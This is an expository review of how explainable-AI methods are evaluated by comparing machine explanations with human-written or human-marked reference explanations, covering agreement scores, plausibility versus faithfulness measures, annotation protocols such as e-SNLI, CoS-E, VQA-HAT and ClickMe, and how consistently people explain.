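# Comparing machine explanations with human explanations: elicitation, similarity scores, and what agreement shows

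## What is compared, and what the comparison is for

Research on explainable AI tries to show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output, such as flagging a comment as abusive or turning down a loan. The field has many methods for generating explanations but no settled way to tell which explanations are good. Checking an explanation against the model's actual reasons would be the natural test, but anyone who could read those reasons off the model would not need the explanation, as Akhavan Rahnama (2023) observes in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. Researchers therefore use substitutes. A common one is to ask people to explain the same case and then compute how close the machine's explanation is to theirs.

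### From a prediction to a score

The procedure has four steps. A model takes an input x and returns an output y. The model itself, or a separate method that someone applies to it, produces a *machine explanation* e of that output. People look at the same input and output and give an explanation of their own, h, which becomes the *reference explanation*. A function s then compares the two and returns an *agreement score*, s(e, h), usually a number between 0 and 1. Papers report the average over all N test examples:

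agreement = (1/N) × [s(e₁, h₁) + s(e₂, h₂) + … + s(e_N, h_N)]

In an invented example, a classifier labels the film review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and I left the cinema smiling" as positive, with a probability of 0.92. An explanation method selects "superb", "cinema" and "smiling" as the words that supported the label. A reader who is told the label and asked to mark the words that justify it selects "acting", "is", "superb" and "smiling". Dividing the number of words in both selections by the number in either gives a similarity score of 2/5, or 0.4. The machine explanation scores below 1 because it includes "cinema" and omits "acting" and "is".

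Real studies do this on a larger scale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. One contains 2,000 film reviews averaging 774 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The third step is complicated because the people who annotate such datasets mostly explain the *correct* label, as Boyd-Graber, Carton and colleagues (2022) note in their conference tutorial, *Human-Centered Evaluation of Explanations*. If the classifier had called the review above negative, the reader's four words would explain an output the classifier never gave, and a low score would be unsurprising. The comparison is straightforward only when the model's and annotators' explanations are for the same output.

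### Forms of explanation

The form of the explanation determines what the function s can compare. The film review shows the simplest form, a *highlight*, which is a set of input words that support the output. Many papers call it a rationale.

A *heat map* gives every word a number, so an input of n words gets a list of scores (a₁, …, aₙ). For an image, the scores go to pixels or patches. These numbers come from several sources:

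- Attention weights are quantities that many language models compute anyway, as they mix information from different words. Researchers can simply read them off.
- Gradients measure how much the output would change if the numerical representation of a word changed by a tiny amount.
- LIME treats the model as a sealed box. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example with words missing, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of the linear model become the scores. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, used 5,000 altered copies for each text.

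A heat map becomes a highlight if one keeps only the k words with the highest scores, and the choice of k affects the result. DeYoung and colleagues set k, for each dataset, to the average length of the human highlights. The human highlights therefore shape at least the length of the machine explanation before the two are compared.

A *free-text explanation* consists of ordinary sentences, such as "The reviewer found the plot slow but loved the acting and went home happy." It can include information that is not in the input. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts the systems that write these explanations by when they write them. Some predict first and then explain the prediction, some write the explanation first and predict from it, and some learn to produce both together. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model also writes step-by-step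 text before its answer, although the original purpose was to improve the answers. The order matters because a text written after the prediction cannot have caused it.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a minimal change to the input that would alter the output. For example, replacing "superb" with "wooden" turns the label negative. Boyd-Graber and colleagues report that human explanations in language datasets are mostly marked words and sometimes sentences, so agreement scores mainly concern those forms rather than counterfactuals.

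### Producing an explanation and rating one

People can rate a machine explanation without writing their own. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, describe the trade-off between the two designs. Rating lets researchers compare several explanation methods directly. In a variant, people correct the machine's explanation, and the size of the correction measures its faults. But the ratings apply only to the explanations that people saw, so a new method needs a new round of raters. Seeing a machine explanation may also sway raters. For example, someone who sees "cinema" already marked may find a reason for it.

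If people produce explanations from the input and the label alone, the machine's markings cannot influence them. Any later method can also be compared with the same explanations, and Mohseni and Ragan chose this design for their benchmark for that reason.

In practice the two designs can be similar. In *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, annotators rate machine highlights from 1 to 5. The instructions include the question "Would you select similar words or phrases to justify the given label?" and reserve the top mark for highlights that closely match a human selection. The rater has to imagine a reference explanation and estimate the agreement by eye. Because the rating doesn't record the imagined reference, nobody can check whether the rater would have chosen those words.

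### Where agreement scores stand among evaluations

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluation methods into three kinds, and much later work follows this division. *Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing a real task, for example by checking whether doctors make better diagnoses when they have the explanation. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (a test of simulatability), or say what would have to change for the output to be different. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure as a proxy for explanation quality.

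Agreement scores are hard to place in this scheme. Mohseni and Ragan call their benchmark human-grounded, and people did make the references. But once the references exist, scoring a new method takes only computation, so the score works as a functionally-grounded proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such proxies are most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them. By that standard, an agreement score needs separate evidence that explanations with higher scores serve some purpose better.

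They also had a different use for human explanations. They wrote that an important baseline in an application-grounded study is how well explanations from people help *other people* do the task. A machine explanation could reach that baseline and look nothing like the human one.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Whether one explanation is "better" than another depends on the property being judged. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they argue that the two should be evaluated separately. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, call an explanation plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct. Sun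 adds *utility*, or whether the explanation helps users reach a goal of their own.

Some purposes require an explanation to be faithful. In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use these notices as their test case in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They read the law as requiring the reasons that the model's decision was actually based on. On that reading, a list of sensible reasons that played no part in the decision would not meet the requirement, even if the applicant was satisfied with it.

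Researchers usually measure plausibility by agreement with human highlights, and Sun describes this agreement as a proxy. The proxy is loose because a reader who marked "acting is superb" might find "left the cinema smiling" just as convincing, yet the two highlights share no words and would score zero. DeYoung and colleagues state that agreement does not establish faithfulness, meaning whether the model relied on the highlighted words.

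To get at reliance they change the input and watch the model. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, and let r be the highlight. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in that probability when the highlighted words are gone:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

*Sufficiency* is the fall when only the highlighted words remain:

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

The class stays fixed throughout, so m still refers to the probability of "positive" even if the deletion changes the classifier's prediction to "negative". Suppose the film review without "superb", "cinema" and "smiling" gets 0.55, and those three words alone get 0.85. Comprehensiveness is then 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37 and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that the words mattered to the prediction. Despite the name, low sufficiency is also good, because it means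 that the words alone give nearly the same probability as the full review. A negative comprehensiveness would mean that removing the supposed reasons for the prediction raised its probability.

For heat maps, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results, so that the score does not depend on a single cut-off. They also report the same figures for random scores, because the size of the drop depends on the model as well as the explanation.

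Neither measure establishes what the model relied on. Deleting words leaves broken text that may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so part of any drop in probability may come from the damage to the text. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can also rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Redundant words help explain why. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for the classifier, a highlight of "superb" alone scores well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because "wonderful" keeps the probability high after "superb" is deleted. The measures are useful tests of particular kinds of dependence, and they are the best-known alternative to asking people.

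### What a score could be measuring

Mohseni and Ragan tested their benchmark by running LIME on Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, and comparing the regions LIME marked in 100 images with those people had marked. Precision was 0.39, so roughly two-fifths of what LIME marked lay inside the human regions. Recall was 0.58, so LIME marked a little under three-fifths of what people had marked. Mohseni and Ragan took the low precision as a sign that LIME was marking irrelevant parts of the image.

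According to that conclusion, the explanation method is at fault. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni object that a mismatch could equally come from an inaccurate model, or from a model that reasons differently from people. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem and adds that the mismatch could also come from people's mistaken intuitions about the task.

The word "cinema" could appear in the machine explanation for two reasons. Perhaps writers who mentioned the cinema in the training reviews had mostly enjoyed the film, so the classifier may rely on the word and the explanation correctly includes it. Or perhaps the classifier ignores the word and the explanation method has made a mistake. The agreement score is 0.4 either way. Deleting "cinema" and checking whether the classifier's output changes from 0.92 would help distinguish the two cases, but that tests faithfulness and needs no human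 reference.

Other researchers use the same kind of score to learn about models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) examines the effects of removing attention layers from a language model to reduce the computation it needs. Four annotators each marked the relevant text in eight examples per dataset, including three that all four marked, and the study scores the heat maps of the full and pruned models against those marks. It treats a change in the score as an effect of the pruning, whereas Mohseni and Ragan attributed their low score to the explanation method. Either interpretation is possible, and the score alone is not enough to tell whether the model or the explanation method is responsible.

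High scores are also open to doubt, especially for free-text explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a separate component writes the explanations and learns to sound like people because it was trained on human-written explanations. Its explanations could closely match the references without any connection to how the model reached its output, and the score would then reflect how persuasive the text is. Experiments therefore have to establish whether similarity to human explanations measures the explanation, the model or the persuasiveness of the text, and they can do so only by varying one of these while holding the others constant.

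## How people are asked to produce explanations

The instructions people get affect what they mark or write about a film review, and so affect an agreement score. Collection protocols differ most in how much evidence people are asked to give and whether they know the correct answer before they start.

### Marking words and writing sentences

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, collected the film-review highlights that DeYoung and colleagues later reused in ERASER. They wanted the highlights as extra training data, not as a standard for judging explanations. They asked annotators to mark the passages in a positive review that would most encourage a reader to watch the film, and the passages in a negative review that would most discourage a reader. Annotators had to mark enough to support the label convincingly,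 but the researchers told them, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything", and let them skim plot summaries. One of the three researchers then marked 1,800 reviews, an average of 8.55 passages in each, always in support of the review's existing label.

Guidelines like these don't specify how much to mark. In a smaller trial, two paid students used the same guidelines, but one marked 5.0 passages per review and the other marked 10.1. Three of the four annotators in the trial took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long to choose a label and mark the reasons as to choose a label alone, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. The increase was probably modest for the first three because they had to find some reasons anyway to choose a label.

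Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, collected highlights and free-text explanations together. They started from SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. In each pair the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw a pair with its correct label and highlighted the words they considered essential. The label determined which words they could mark:

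- For entailment, they had to mark at least one word in the first sentence.
- For contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence.
- For neutral pairs, they could mark words only in the second sentence. Camburu and colleagues wanted to stress that the relation runs in one direction and to stop workers from confusing the two sentences.

The rule for neutral pairs can prevent workers from highlighting words that their explanation relies on. In one neutral pair, the first sentence describes a child laughing in a swing with a woman behind her, and the second describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The written explanation is that a child need not be a daughter and a woman need not be a mother. The worker could not highlight "child" and "woman" because they are in the first sentence. A machine highlight that included those two words would score lower as a result.

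After highlighting, workers wrote their explanation. Browser checks required at least three tokens, at least half of the highlighted words in their original spelling, and some words the worker had not highlighted. The last requirement was there because a good explanation should connect the key words. Workers could not copy either sentence. Camburu and colleagues also searched for uninformative templates filled in with the two sentences, such as "Just because … doesn't mean …", and had workers redo the 11% of explanations that matched one. In total, 6,325 workers contributed. Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation or test pair has three.

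The researchers then graded 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.62%. The rate was highest, at 19.55%, for entailment, the only label that required workers to justify *every* part of the second sentence that was missing from the first. For the other labels, one good reason was enough. Camburu and colleagues attributed many of the entailment errors to workers who gave only one reason to save time.

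*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes CoS-E, a dataset of human explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday life, collected with a similar procedure. Workers saw the question, the options and the correct answer. They highlighted words in the question and wrote an explanation of at least four words. Only one person explained each question. The researchers had workers replace formulaic explanations, such as that the answer "is the only option that is correct".

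Since the workers knew the answer, they often wrote it down. In the first version of the dataset, 58% of the explanations contain it. When Rajani and colleagues gave BERT, a language model from 2018, the human explanations along with the questions, its accuracy rose from 63.8% to 89.8%. With the explanations but without the questions, it reached 84.5%. They call this an unfair setting and use it only as an upper bound. Because the human explanations often contain the answer, a machine explanation can also raise its agreement score by naming the same answer, whatever reason it gives.

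### Enough evidence, or all of it

An annotator who stops after finding convincing support leaves other evidence unmarked. DeYoung and colleagues therefore hired people to mark *all* the evidence in some of the ERASER test documents. In the validation data for film reviews, the original highlights cover 7.45% of the text, while the exhaustive ones cover 19.10%. The exhaustive annotators marked about 12 passages per review, compared with 8 originally, and their passages were about twice as long. For Evidence Inference, a dataset of full-text reports of clinical trials, the share of text marked rose from 1.38% to 4.47%. Exhaustive marking is expensive when it requires expertise. Medical professionals spent 31 minutes on an average trial report, at a cost of $13, whereas a film review took about five minutes.

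The difference is large enough to change how a machine explanation is judged. Suppose a machine's highlight matches the exhaustive one exactly, and the original highlight lies entirely inside it. Scored against the original, only 39% (7.45/19.10) of the machine's words would count as correct. Mohseni and Ragan found the same precision for LIME on images and concluded that LIME was marking irrelevant regions. In the film reviews, however, the words scored as incorrect would all be real evidence that the first annotator had no reason to mark.

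### Uncovering parts of an image

For images, researchers usually ask people to reveal the parts that matter. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed people a blurred photograph and a question about it, such as how many players are visible. People sharpened parts of the photograph by rubbing them with the mouse. The researchers tested three versions of the task by asking a second group to answer the question from the partly sharpened images.

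| What the first group saw | Second group's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Blurred image, no answer | 75.2 |
| Blurred image and correct answer | 78.7 |
| Blurred image, original image and correct answer | 71.2 |
| (Comparison: second group saw the original image) | 80.0 |

People who weren't shown the answer sometimes stopped too early. Someone might find two players, answer "two" and never uncover the third. People who could see the original image did worst, although they had the most information. Das and colleagues think the task became unnatural because participants had to imagine what someone who couldn't see the picture would need. They chose the version with the blurred image and the answer, and used it to build the VQA-HAT dataset, which has maps for 59,849 image-question pairs from about 800 workers.

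People in that version were told to sharpen as few regions as possible while still letting someone else answer. The accuracy test checks only whether someone else can answer, so a map that reveals too much passes easily. Das and colleagues acknowledge that any larger region containing the right part is also sufficient, and they counted on payment per task to keep people from sharpening more than they needed. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) warns that the maps become noisy when people sharpen irrelevant regions.

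To collect many more maps for use as training data, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) made a game called ClickMe, described in *Learning what and where to attend*. Players saw a photograph with the name of the object in it and painted over the parts most informative for recognising that object. Meanwhile, a neural network received only the painted parts, and the round ended when it classified the object correctly or after seven seconds. Faster recognition earned more points, and top scorers won gift cards. The game drew 1,235 players and produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images. Players nearly always painted the face in pictures of animals.

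ClickMe players may have learned what the network responds to, in which case the maps would partly describe a machine. Clicktionary, an earlier game described in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017), avoided this problem by pairing two people, who took turns in two roles to name the object together. The researchers averaged the maps over all pairs. Because every player needed a human partner, the game covered only a few hundred images. For ClickMe, Linsley and colleagues checked whether the 200 most active players improved with practice. The network recognised 53.64% of images in the first half of their rounds and 53.61% in the second, so the players had apparently not learned what it responds to.

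Linsley and colleagues also tested the maps on 120 new people, who had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. Accuracy peaked when 40% of the area marked in ClickMe was visible, which is about 6% of the pixels. When the picture was revealed using maps of where people look when they have no task, accuracy did not peak until the whole image was visible. This is good evidence that the painted regions are sufficient for people to recognise the object. It doesn't show that players painted everything they would have used, and they had little reason to do so, because they had only seven seconds and earned points for speed.

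### Recording where people look

Eye tracking uses a camera to record where people look, and for how long, while they do the task, so they don't have to explain anything. Zaidan and colleagues suggested it in 2007 as a way to collect highlights passively. *WebQAmGaze* (2023), which presents a dataset of people reading in front of a webcam, argues for using gaze on the grounds that deliberate highlighting takes time and introduces annotators' subjectivity and biases.

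*Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) used that dataset to test how well gaze can replace marked words. Participants (126 for English, 51 for Spanish and only 19 for German) looked for the answer to a question in a short text. The researchers measured how often a word in the marked answer received more reading time than a word outside it. The averages ranged from 59% to 73%, where chance is 50%. Gaze recovers the marked words only weakly, but ranking methods for explaining language models by gaze gave a similar order to ranking them by marked words. The marked words in this dataset are the answer itself, two or three words on average, and a reader has to look at much more of the text to find them.

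Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *AiR*, object to deblurring with a mouse because it happens after the fact and may not reflect where people look when they answer a question. They had 20 people wear headsets with eye trackers, showed them a question and then an image for three seconds, and recorded their answers. Unlike in VQA-HAT, nobody saw the correct answer first. About 78% of answers were right, and they made separate gaze maps for right and wrong answers.

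Gaze data records where people searched as well as what they used as evidence. Someone looking for a bag will look at a chair and reject it, and the gaze map doesn't distinguish the chair from the bag. Two protocols collect verbal explanations along with gaze. In *Attune* (2026), a tool for studying the attention of robot operators, 12 people annotated their own eye movements, giving reasons for leaving one place and for arriving at the next. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026), 58 people spoke their reasoning aloud over 7,109 trials while a tracker recorded their right eye 1,000 times a second. The researchers did not use the speech to write training examples for their model, because some participants explained far more than others. So eye tracking alone avoids the problem of how much explanation to ask for, but researchers face it again when they ask people to explain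 why they looked where they did.

### No reference for the model's mistakes

In most of these protocols, people explain the correct answer, whatever the model's output was, which is the problem Boyd-Graber and colleagues describe. Camburu and colleagues gave workers the correct label, Das and colleagues the correct answer, and Linsley and colleagues the name of the object. Rajani and colleagues asked workers why "the predicted output" was the most appropriate answer, but showed them the correct answer rather than a model's prediction.

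How much this matters depends on the model's accuracy. A handwritten-digit classifier that is right 99% of the time leaves few cases without a usable reference, but BERT without explanations got more than a third of the CoS-E validation questions wrong.

One remedy is to leave out the cases the model got wrong. Camburu and colleagues graded the first 100 explanations from one of their models but counted only the 80 for which it had predicted the correct label. Brandl and colleagues dropped texts on which a model's answer overlapped too little with the correct one. This keeps the comparison fair for each case, but the average covers only the model's successes, and two models that make different mistakes are scored on different cases. Including the wrong answers is arguably worse, because an explanation that faithfully shows why the model went wrong will usually get a low score.

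Researchers can also collect human explanations of wrong answers. Zaidan and colleagues got a few by accident in a task where annotators chose the label themselves. One annotator wrongly judged some reviews to be negative, and this annotator's highlights overlapped with four passages that another annotator had marked as support for a *positive* label. One of them begins "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". A score based on word overlap would count the shared words as agreement, even though the two annotators drew opposite conclusions from them.

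The gaze maps for wrong answers in AiR are more systematic, and 934 of its 1,422 questions have maps for both right and wrong answers. But the wrong-answer maps show where people looked when they answered incorrectly, and a model may give a different wrong answer, or the same one for a reason no person would have.

### Asking people to explain a misclassification

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to edit images that a network had misclassified. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on quick sketches of five kinds of object, then selected 50 misclassified digits and 30 misclassified sketches. Participants read, for example, that the image was a 5 and that the program had labelled it a 3. They then edited it with a digital pen and eraser "to help the program correctly label the image". The edited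 picture is a human counterfactual explanation. Forty-two computer science students edited the digits, and five people edited the sketches in a pilot.

The researchers ran four algorithms on the same mistakes. Min-Edit looks for the smallest change that gives the desired label. CEM-PN and VLK also favour small changes but add a penalty for images unlike the training data. Revise uses a separate model that generates realistic images, and searches among those. Delaney and colleagues measured the size of each edit in two ways, where Iᵢ is the brightness of pixel i before the edit and I′ᵢ its brightness afterwards:

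L1 = Σ |Iᵢ − I′ᵢ|  L2 = √( Σ (Iᵢ − I′ᵢ)² )

On the digits, people made significantly larger edits than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK by both L1 and L2. Revise made larger edits than people by L1, but its edits did not differ reliably from theirs by L2.

Other measures assess how typical the edited image is of its correct class. For "confidence", the researchers ran the network repeatedly with random units switched off and averaged the probability it gave the class. For "substitutability", they trained a simple classifier only on the edited images and compared its accuracy with the accuracy of a classifier trained on well-chosen typical examples, which was set to 100.

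| Source of the edit | Confidence, digits | Confidence, sketches | Substitutability, digits | Substitutability, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.34 | 42.7 | 41.3 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.19 | 43.2 | 41.5 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.31 | 49.3 | 45.9 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.16 | 45.8 | 49.4 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 | 50.1 | 56.0 |

People did best on all four of these, but Revise scored much higher on a test of whether the edited digit lies among real images (0.32, against 0.06 for people). When the network mistook a sketch of a helicopter for a mushroom, people drew rotor blades. Revise produced nothing, and the other algorithms made almost invisible changes to a few pixels.

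Delaney and colleagues conclude that people don't explain by making minimal edits and that the usual claims about the plausibility of these algorithms are wrong. The instruction may account for some of this, since anyone trying to help a program recognise a 5 has good reason to draw an unmistakable one. To check, the researchers told half of the 42 students to make the smallest possible changes. Those students made smaller edits, but still larger ones than the algorithms did. However, students can't calculate which pixels will flip the network's output, as an algorithm can. The study is therefore strong evidence that people and these algorithms produce different things, but weaker evidence about which kind people would rather receive. The researchers also compared each algorithm's image with the average of all the human edits, and averaging may itself make a digit look more typical.

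The edits also don't fully supply the missing references. People added pixels more often than they erased them, so their edits mostly show what a good 5 should have, not why the network classified the image as a 3. The participants had no way to find that out.

### Explaining a system whose causes are known

Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, removed that uncertainty by telling people exactly how the system worked. They also compared explanations that people wrote with explanations that people rated. Their systems were Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each. In the story for one network, called Circuit, an alien gets a fever only if two proteins are present. Disease A produces both proteins, B produces one, and C and D each produce the other. Participants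 learned how common each disease is and then wrote the single best explanation of one alien's fever. A simpler network, Pearl, involves a disease, a genetic risk and a vaccination.

The researchers used the answers to test four formal theories of what makes an explanation good. Let o be the observation and h a possible explanation:

- Most Probable Explanation chooses the h with the highest p(h | o), where h has to give a value to every unobserved variable.
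- Most Relevant Explanation chooses the h that makes the observation likely compared with the alternatives, by maximising p(o | h) / Σ p(o | h′), where the sum runs over all other explanations h′.
- Explanation Tree adds one variable at a time, choosing the most informative, and ranks the results by p(h | o).
- Causal Explanation Tree also adds variables one at a time but scores an explanation by how much *bringing about* h would raise the probability of o, that is, by log [p(o | set h) / p(o)].

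One group of 109 people wrote explanations, and the researchers correlated each theory's ranking with how often people gave each explanation. Another 165 people rated ready-made explanations on a slider from very bad to very good. For this group, the researchers scored each theory by the overlap between the top of its ranking and the top of each person's, added up over all ranks. The figures below for the two tree theories use only the scoring rule, not the step-by-step construction.

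| Theory | Written, Circuit (correlation) | Written, Pearl (correlation) | Rated, Circuit (maximum 7) | Rated, Pearl (maximum 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Probable Explanation | −0.06 | 0.32 | 5.26 | 2.64 |
| Most Relevant Explanation | 0.20 | 0.83 | 5.43 | 2.96 |
| Explanation Tree | 0.08 | 0.17 | 4.99 | 2.55 |
| Causal Explanation Tree | 0.22 | 0.93 | 5.60 | 3.00 |

The same two theories fit people's responses best whether people write explanations or rate them, and neither theory simply picks the most probable explanation. This is some evidence that the two methods measure similar preferences. But the ratings distinguish between the theories much less than the written answers to Pearl do, and in Circuit even the best correlations with written answers are small and just short of statistical significance.

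The fever story also shows that people can give very different explanations even when they all have the same complete information. Forty per cent of the written answers to Circuit named A alone, and 43% named B together with C, even though that combination is less probable and more complicated. Pacer and colleagues point out that a method that returns one best explanation can never match both groups. If a single person wrote the reference explanation, as is the case for every CoS-E question, the explanation "disease A" could get full marks or none depending on who that person was.

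## How consistent and how good human explanations are

Researchers test how much a reference explanation depends on who gave it by asking several people to explain the same case and comparing the results. They have done this for highlights and written explanations, and found that people agree much more about which words matter than about why.

### Agreement on highlights

Two people who each mark only a few words will agree on most of the text by accident, because both leave most of it unmarked. If each marks a random tenth of the words, they make the same decision about 82% of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Let p_o be the share of words on which two people agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance:

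κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If the two people in the example agree on 95% of the words, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.72.

DeYoung and colleagues report kappa for six of the seven ERASER datasets. They also give F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Dataset | Kappa | F1 | Documents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
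| BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 199 | Each of three hired annotators with their majority |
| CoS-E | 0.62 | 0.65 | 100 | Research team with the existing highlights |
| Film reviews | 0.71 | 0.80 | 96 | Each of two hired annotators with their majority |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 99 | Research team with the existing highlights |
| e-SNLI | 0.74 | 0.80 | 9,807 | Each of three crowd workers with their majority |
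| FEVER (checking claims against sources) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 24 | Research team with the existing highlights |

DeYoung and colleagues call this agreement substantial or better, but some of the comparisons overstate it. In BoolQ and e-SNLI, the majority includes the vote of the person being compared with it. If three people each marked half the words at random, their kappa with one another would be 0, but each would have a kappa of 0.5 with the majority. A majority is even harder to interpret for the film reviews, which had two annotators. Recall there is 0.99, which suggests that a word counted only if both annotators had marked it. If so, the precision of 0.69 is the better measure, and it means that on average about 69% of the words one person marked were also marked by the other.

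The highest figure, for FEVER, comes from only 24 documents. In most of these datasets people select whole sentences, so two people who choose the same sentence agree on all its words. Agreement also varies a lot within a dataset. In CoS-E, the standard deviation of kappa is 0.31, half the average. These figures matter when interpreting any machine's score, because agreement between people sets the human ceiling.

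### Different reasons for the same label

People can highlight the same words for different reasons. In an example from *LiTEx* (2025), a study of natural language inference (the task in e-SNLI), two annotators both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One wrote that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other wrote that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. A score based on highlights would count this as full agreement.

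Written explanations make such differences visible, but they also differ in wording when the reason is the same. Camburu and colleagues measured the overlap between their annotators with BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the short word sequences a text shares with its references. They scored the third explanation of each e-SNLI test pair against the other two and got 22.51 out of 100. They then scored their models against the same two references and graded a sample of the explanations by hand:

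| Source of the explanation | BLEU | Correct, by hand grading |
|---|---|---|
| Third annotator | 22.51 | not graded separately |
| Model that predicts, then explains | 22.40 | 35% |
| Model that explains, then predicts | 24.14 | 50% |
| The same, with attention | 27.58 | 64% |

By BLEU score, the best model's explanations were closer to the reference explanations than another person's were, but about a third of the model's explanations were wrong, compared with about a tenth of the human ones. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and graded the explanations by hand instead.

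*LiTEx* shows how much of the low overlap comes from different reasoning. A trained annotator sorted the explanations for 1,002 e-SNLI pairs into eight kinds of reason, such as a relation between word meanings, something the first sentence doesn't mention, or general knowledge about the world. A second annotator, working on a separate sample, agreed closely (kappa 0.86). In 61% of the pairs, the explanations for a single label contained more than one kind of reason. The share was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral pairs. (A few long explanations contained two reasons from one person, so the share of pairs on which *people* differed is slightly lower.)

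In one entailment pair, the first sentence describes a person in a straw hat working outside, with a pile of coconuts on the ground. The second describes a person near a pile of coconuts. One annotator relied on word meaning: "With a pile of coconuts implies near a pile of coconuts." Another reasoned that someone who is with a pile on the ground must be near it. The third explanation was "A person standing near a pile of coconuts would be standing outside", but the second sentence doesn't mention being outside. Two of the three reference explanations are therefore valid and one is arguably a mistake, but a similarity score treats them all alike.

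Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the same categories to two datasets whose annotators chose the label themselves. When all four annotators chose the same label, two of them gave the same kind of reason 76% of the time in one dataset and 62% in the other. The wording of their explanations was hardly more similar when they agreed on the label than when they didn't. In the second dataset, the overlap in single words was 40% when all four agreed and 37% when they used all three labels.

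Annotators can also give similar reasons for different labels. For one item in both datasets, annotators read that an author began with some hunches about agency management and had to decide whether it follows that the hunches were unrealistic. One annotator chose neutral because "It is not clear how realistic the hypotheses were." Another chose contradiction because "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." Both explanations rely on what the text leaves out.

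### Personal habits and changes of mind

Some of this variation is consistent across items. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify which of four annotators had written a label and its explanation. They represented each text's meaning as a list of numbers and subtracted the part that came from the sentences being explained. The classifier was right 57% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time when they averaged 50 annotations by the same person. The labels contribute to this accuracy because some annotators choose neutral more often than others, but a classifier using only writing habits (such as length, hedging words and quotation) was still right 50% of the time from a single annotation.

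Averaging an agreement score over many test examples doesn't remove the effect of who wrote the reference explanations. If the same few people wrote them all, a model that happens to share their habits scores slightly higher on every example.

The same person may also give a different reason for the same label when the evidence changes. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) had five people judge each of 225 statements twice, once against a caption and once against the photograph it describes. It then compared the explanations for the 170 statements whose pattern of disagreement had changed. Of 850 pairs of explanations, 234 kept both the label and the reason, while 157 kept the label but changed the reason. Because a photograph shows things a caption leaves out, these figures don't measure how consistently people explain the same evidence. But they do mean that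 a reference explanation written for a caption can be a poor standard for a model that sees the photograph, even if the label is still right.

### Differences between groups of people

Explanations may also vary systematically with age or background. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) collected highlights from 744 people, split into six groups by age (younger or older) and by whether they were Black, Latino or white. The items came from two datasets of review sentiment and from CoS-E. Annotators chose their own labels, and the researchers compared highlights only for the 522 items on which all six groups had chosen the same label.

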